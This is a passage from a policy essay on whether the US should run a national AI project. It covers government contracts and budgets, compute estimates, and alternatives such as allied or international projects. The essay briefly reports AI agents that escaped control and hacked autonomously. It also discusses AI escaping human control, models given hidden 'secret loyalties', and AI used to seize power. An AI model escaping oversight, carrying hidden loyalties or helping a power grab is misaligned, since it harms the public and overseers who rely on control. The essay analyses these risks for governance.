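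The government would keep the weights of the existing models, which could be valuable for a while. But since 2024 the leading model has typically kept first place for about seven weeks, so a seized company that lost its researchers would soon fall behind. Anthropic also rents much of its computing power from companies such as Google and Amazon, so seizing Anthropic alone would not give the government their data centres.

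Groves had a much easier task in 1942 because his scientists had no comparable private employer to go to, and many feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A government that wanted today's researchers would probably have to persuade them too, or pay them very well, and it could do either without seizing their employer.

### Shareholder, customer and regulator

Each of these measures has some justification on its own, but the same government may now be buying from an AI company, investing in it and deciding how strictly to regulate it. Emil Michael, for example, negotiated with Anthropic over the Pentagon's contract and wrote the memorandum that justified blacklisting it. He now helps lead the body that will recommend a federal policy for the industry. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. If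 the government had owned shares in OpenAI at the time, the remark could have benefited that investment.

The US government already both regulates chip exports and stands to profit from them. Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the revenue when Nvidia sold its H200 chips to China. Officials who decide whether such a sale is safe therefore know that refusing it would cost the Treasury money. China has bought few of the chips, so the sums may be small for now.

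The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb programme from the Army, and later had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics argued that it put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could similarly have one body buy AI models and give another the power to block their release. The regulator would need its own staff and budget, because an official who depended on the Pentagon for either could not easily overrule it.

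### The budget and the new Congress

The Genesis Mission's next budget is unsettled. The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new office for AI and quantum technology in the Energy Department, but both houses of Congress rejected the request. The Senate's appropriations committee has since proposed up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work. The department has temporary funding at last year's level through 11 December 2026. Gil told FedScoop that the programme could not reach the scale he wants "without Congress making it their own". The companies could not easily make up the difference, since much of what they offer is computing time and access to models, which a laboratory cannot use to pay its staff.

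Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of the most powerful models take part in a government testing programme before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. It would also require officials to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Like other pending bills, it will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before the Congress elected in November meets on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

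The bill would put the testing programme in the Energy Department, which is a sensible choice in many ways because the department has nuclear scientists, large computers and long experience of classified work. But the department would be testing models from companies that supply the Genesis Mission, and it might be reluctant to fail a partner whose computing power its laboratories use. Clayton's report is due about a month after the new Congress meets, early enough to influence any new version of the bill.

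## Proposals for a single national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a national AI project its top recommendation. It called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability" (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). Two years later the United States still had no such project. The Genesis Mission has also been compared to the Manhattan Project, but it mostly builds tools for scientists, whereas a national project would build the most capable models itself.

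### The case for a project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national AI project in June 2024. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would make existing weapons obsolete within years, so the US government will not leave its development to a start-up. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks a government project would be better than private development.

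Somebody will command these systems, and he would rather it be an elected government than a chief executive, because a government has courts, a constitution and officers who can refuse illegal orders. He also thinks competing companies would find it hard to slow down at the critical moment, whereas a national project well ahead of China could use some of its lead to solve safety problems. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up. In his example, officials must decide whether ambiguous test results justify delaying a training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the model. He admits he isn't confident that a government would handle this well.

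He does not expect the government to hire every researcher. The companies might instead "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture that works for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, then return to civilian products once the danger has passed.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year on the security side of the case for a national project and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and AI researchers. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), concludes that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, China could learn of an advance at OpenAI before the US government does. If the companies are penetrated, the United States has no real lead until it secures their laboratories, and faster American research may help China as much as America.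 Harris and Harris want the government to secure the research before speeding it up, and to actively delay China's progress in the meantime.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and many passages are blacked out in the published version, including most of the details about delaying China. The general worry is still reasonable, since the Soviet Union got the design of the plutonium bomb out of Los Alamos, which was far more secretive than any AI company.

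Harris and Harris propose that private companies build the models while the Department of Energy supervises security, safety and the chain of command. They do not want officials to manage the research. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, thought the government would manage it badly. Investors would earn a return on any model that was safe to sell, and public money would pay for the security and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

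### Aschenbrenner's dates

Aschenbrenner expected that in about 2026 or 2027 the US government would start asking whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The commission recommended one only five months after he published. He also thought a frightening demonstration, such as autonomous hacking, might prompt the government to act. OpenAI's escaped agents hacked autonomously in July 2026.

The government's response, mainly the voluntary White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force, was much weaker than he had predicted. He had expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, but both houses rejected a request for $1.2 billion for an AI and quantum office. At the start of December 2026, the companies had not merged, and no research team had moved to a secure government site. The Pentagon had excluded one of the leading companies from its contracts.

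Situational Awareness forecasts a single national AI project in "late 26/27/28", so the forecast has not failed yet. It is also easier to meet than it sounds, because Aschenbrenner would count a close contracting relationship with the government as a version of the project. A fair test at the end of 2028 would be whether the government decides when the leading developers start and stop training their models.

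His argument is weak where it assumes that officials who take superintelligence seriously will want to take charge of it. As of 2026, the Trump administration talks about superintelligence often and wants the United States to get there first, but it has concluded that private companies are the best way to do that.

### How much computing power Apollo money would buy

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated what a project could achieve if it pooled private computing power and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Moon programme. The table also includes what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

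| Yardstick | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, 0.4% of GDP | 122 |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo, 0.8% of GDP | 244 |
| Capital expenditure planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 | 725 |

(The second figure covers everything NASA did at the time, so it is about twice the share that Apollo alone received.)

Their calculation starts with $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth of it for buildings and other costs, and spend the rest on chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when they started counting, did about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar it cost, and they assume that this improves by 30% a year. A training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, but less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations. Multiplied together, this gives

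0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Another method adds up all the Nvidia chips that American companies would own by 2027 if sales followed their trend. The total is equivalent to 27 million H100s, which would provide about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline estimate lies between the two methods' results, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest model at the time of the estimate.

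The claim that a national project would save two years comes from comparing its timeline with the industry trend. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and a 500-fold increase takes roughly four and a half years at that rate. The industry would have reached that scale on its own between mid-2029 and the end of the decade.

Berg and Ho estimate that such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts, which is more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. But the power estimate looks low. At the wattage Berg and Ho give for H100 servers, 27 million of the chips would draw about 38 gigawatts. They arrive at a fifth of that by assuming that later chips are much more efficient and also, it seems, that a chip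 working at 40% of its top speed uses only 40% of its power. Real chips draw a good deal more than that at 40% speed, so the planned plants might not be enough.

They mention other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project and cut off its chip supply at the same time. Developers also have to run a series of smaller tests before they risk a very large training run, and a government can't skip all of them by spending more money.

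### What pooling would still add

Company spending has since passed both levels. The $725 billion planned for 2026 is about three times NASA's share at the peak of Apollo and six times the Manhattan Project's. The figure isn't directly comparable, because it includes data centres worldwide and some ordinary cloud computing, and leaves out spending by every other AI company. But if only a third of it went on AI in the United States, it would still match NASA's peak share.

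An "Apollo-sized" budget would therefore no longer be a dramatic increase. If the government added $244 billion a year to what these four companies spend, and divided it among the same things in the same proportions, the total would rise by about a third. At fourfold growth a year, the industry grows by that proportion in two and a half months.

Pooling computing power could still matter because it is divided among rivals. In an invented example, five equal companies each use a fifth of their computing power for their largest training run, so each run gets 4% of the country's total. If the companies merged and still used a fifth for their largest run, it would get 20% of the total, a fivefold increase that would put it about 14 months ahead of the trend. If they put everything into one run, the increase would be 25-fold and the run would be more than two years ahead.

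Putting all the computing power into one run would leave none for customers or smaller experiments, and the government would have to replace customers' payments or do without them. The fivefold case is more realistic. Berg and Ho similarly estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and save about a year.

Even a year's worth of extra computing power might not bring a year's worth of progress. OpenAI's figures suggest that most of its improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from reasoning and later stages of training, so a much larger pre-training run may not be what the field most needs. A merger would also let each company's researchers learn the methods that the others keep secret, which more funding alone could not do. Nobody outside the companies knows how much those methods overlap.

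The argument that only a state can afford the next step has also weakened. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that building a training cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company". The four companies planned to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026. The argument would be stronger if the decisive cluster cost trillions.

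### One project would hold more power

In a Forethought note on having one AI project or several, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson do not settle how merging projects would affect racing with China. They lean against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power.

They see several ways this could happen. A single project would remove rival companies, whose employees understand AI well enough to spot misconduct in each other's systems and have a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell good models cheaply and soon, whereas a monopoly could keep its best models for itself while everyone else fell further behind. A president could also control a single project much more closely than five companies. In the worst case, a small group would use the project's AI to seize power permanently. The group might give the models "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to favour particular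 people, which would be harder to detect if no outsider had comparable expertise.

Aschenbrenner fears much the same thing from a private chief executive. He points out that we don't check the government's nuclear weapons by letting companies build their own, and he trusts the institutions that already restrain the armed forces. But those institutions work partly because a coup needs many soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and AI could do much of their work. Bostrom (2025) raises this danger in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He also notes that the Manhattan Project had so little oversight that Harry Truman, as vice-president, did not know it existed until Roosevelt died.

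Supporters of a single national project have proposed safeguards. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm its leaders. Harris and Harris want several people to approve major decisions independently, with these checks in place before the project builds anything dangerous. Forethought describes a narrower project that would only do pre-training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

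Hadshar and Davidson think all such rules would be less reliable than real competitors, because a very powerful project could ignore the rules. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company with other customers. Employees of a national project might object to such a use, but they would have no independent business to fall back on.

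Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. If that risk were 50%, who was supposed to be in charge would matter less, and anything that reduced the rush to develop AI would matter more. They also say that the choice between a single project and several makes less difference than whether the chosen arrangement is a good or bad version of its kind.

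### Fewer targets for thieves, and fewer chances of disaster

Merging AI companies into a single project could improve security because a spy needs to breach only one company to steal advanced model weights. If five equally advanced companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41%. A single project would be safer unless it attracted so many more attacks that its own chance of theft rose above 41%.

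The government could also lower the 10% without a merger, by protecting several companies or making them protect themselves. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met even the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth and fifth levels, meant to stop hostile states, could require researchers to work in windowless rooms without personal devices and to answer questions about money and foreign relatives before being hired. A company that did this alone would lose staff and time to its competitors, but a rule that applied to all of them would mostly remove that disadvantage. Anthropic voluntarily accepted a delay of at least six weeks to fix its security, but reaching the higher levels would probably take far longer.

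If any one badly controlled superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, each additional developer also adds another chance of such an accident. This is a good argument for a single project only if that project is about as careful as each of the five companies would have been. One hurried project with a 41% risk of disaster would be no safer than five careful companies with independent risks of 10% each. The companies' risks are unlikely to be independent, however, since they use similar methods and may share the same blind spots.

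### Would a slower project be worse?

A merger might slow AI down, contrary to the calculation about pooled computing power. Five companies would have to choose one design, move to secure offices and agree on who was in charge, and some of their best researchers would leave. There would also no longer be five management teams trying different ideas. The Manhattan Project is poor evidence against this, since it did not merge thriving companies.

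Half a year of reorganisation could use up most of the American lead, which is a serious drawback for people who mainly fear China.

People who mainly fear the technology could see the same delay as the best reason for a merger. A single developer could also pause for a few months without losing its place to another American company, and Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a government would find it easier to halt one project than several. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. Even so, they oppose a national project because they expect it to race to build superintelligence first.

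This disagreement weakens the political case for a project. Some of its supporters would want it to go faster and others slower. A president who had promoted it to Congress as the way to beat China would probably side with those who wanted speed.

### Why China might not stand by

Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a national project would use too much electricity to hide from China. Harris and Harris expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American project, perhaps by quietly delaying exports of transformers and other data centre equipment. But they argue that China is already spying and investing heavily, so a project might not provoke much that isn't happening anyway. That is plausible for spying, but a project might still prompt Beijing to merge China's AI companies, which it has not attempted.

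Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. But if governments believe that, the losing side has a strong reason to attack before its rival succeeds. The winner might be unable to control such a powerful system, and if it could, whoever commanded the system could also overthrow democracy at home. They therefore see the race as a problem of trust, since both countries would prefer mutual restraint. This corresponds to the coordination game in RAND's model, where caution lasts only if each side trusts the other.

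That trust is hard to establish. Harris and Harris write that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. They would consider an agreement only if technology could verify it, for example through tamper-resistant chips that report their activity, which they thought were years away. This doesn't refute Katzke and Futerman, because if mistrust is the obstacle, countries in a race need verification technology more urgently than another data centre.

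*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of restraint that needs less trust. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", each country holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them with AI. The sabotage might start with spying and cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing a data centre. If the threat is credible, a government gains little by hurrying. A Manhattan Project for AI would be a bad idea in these conditions because it would put the country's most threatening work in one conspicuous place.

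Barnett and Scher explain why this arrangement might not last. Countries must be able to see and disrupt each other's progress, so security has to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to get in. This conflicts with the plan of Harris and Harris, who want security that China cannot break. If that plan succeeded, China could no longer rely on a cyberattack and might think it had to choose between giving in and using force.

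Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both for a national project and for a world of lightly regulated companies. They think a project would make misuse by terrorists less likely, but war and permanent authoritarian rule more likely. These ratings are judgements. They list seven things that could go wrong with a project, from losing the lead to a power grab at the end. If a project had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, independently of the others, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding all seven.

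### Alternatives, and what each would do to the race

Several proposals are meant to keep some advantages of a single project while avoiding its worst risks. They differ considerably in which race they would make less intense.

| Proposal | Race among American companies | Race with China |
|---|---|---|
| Central project with safety rules | Ends, although a deadline could replace it | Could get worse |
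| Partnership with allies | Ends if the remaining companies join | Continues, probably with a longer American lead |
| International project open to new members | Ends among members | Eases if China joins or accepts benefits for staying out |
| Companies open to investors worldwide | Continues unless one company absorbs the others | Could ease slightly |
| Regulated private competition | Continues within common limits | Depends on how much the rules slow American companies |

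*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether to have one. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Both staff and leaders could stop work in an emergency. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse permission to train a new model. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the estimates did not come only from the people managing that risk.

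She also wants an emergency channel based on CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Fast warnings would help only if somebody acted on them, as Thiokol's managers failed to do before *Challenger* flew. The board's power to say no is therefore probably her most valuable proposal, and the one a president in a hurry would most want to weaken.

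Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which one American contractor builds with money and parts from several countries. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for being late and over budget. The partnership would train one frontier model as a pilot and, if that went well, absorb the remaining projects. The allies include the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which together make most of the equipment and chips that AI depends on. The partnership could therefore keep a long lead and take more time over safety. China might also fear a surprise attack less if the United States needed its allies' support.

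Belfield ranks the partnership first for avoiding harmful races, private companies second and a purely national project last. He ranks the partnership last for feasibility. He intends these rankings to start a discussion. The ranking on races is open to question, because a partnership that included every important chipmaker and excluded China might seem at least as threatening to Beijing as an American project would.

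Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project founded by the United States, four English-speaking allies, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could also join. Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits and access to some models as long as they didn't try to build their own. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding member could switch off all of them.

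The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two thirds. The draft treaty does not list starting a training run as a major decision, so the United States could largely set the pace of development alone, within a safety policy that two thirds had approved. This makes the United States more likely to join, but is less reassuring to China. The author still tentatively favours the idea but has become more doubtful since first writing the proposal, partly because commercial incentives might make AI safe enough without it.

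Bostrom would leave AI development to companies and let investors from any country, including China, buy shares in them, up to a limit such as 20% per country. Governments would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this shared ownership would reduce enmity, as do the shares that AI companies hold in each other. Dividends would not reassure a government that feared for its survival, and Bostrom claims only that the proposal might make rivals somewhat less willing to race.

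He also argues that open ownership would be fairer than a national project, which would leave out the 95.8% of people who don't live in the United States. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. World share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. The comparison leaves out how much control people have. An American without savings could vote on a national project but would have no say in a company.

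Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 moved the industry a little closer to Bostrom's model. It did not end the race among American companies, and Bostrom acknowledges that a company that refuses to build something harmful may lose the business to another. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the single-company version, the government would waive antitrust law and let one developer buy the rest, which would stop the domestic race without public ownership.

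Regulated competition would change the least. The government would leave several companies in place, require strong security from all of them, and make each get approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought also suggests making the leader sell older models to its rivals, so that no company could get too far ahead. A company would then gain much less by skipping precautions. The FDA's minimum standard for Covid vaccines had a similar effect on vaccine makers. The rules would slow only American companies, though, so how strict they were would depend partly on how much of the US lead over China the government was willing to give up.

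Aschenbrenner objects that a regulator could not keep up with events changing every week. This objection applies most strongly to a regulator that waits for companies to submit paperwork. Officials who worked inside the laboratories and had the power to stop a training run could act about as quickly as the managers of a national project. A government could also merge the companies later if regulation failed. Separating them after a merger would be much harder, because their researchers would all know the same secrets and a single owner would hold their best model.
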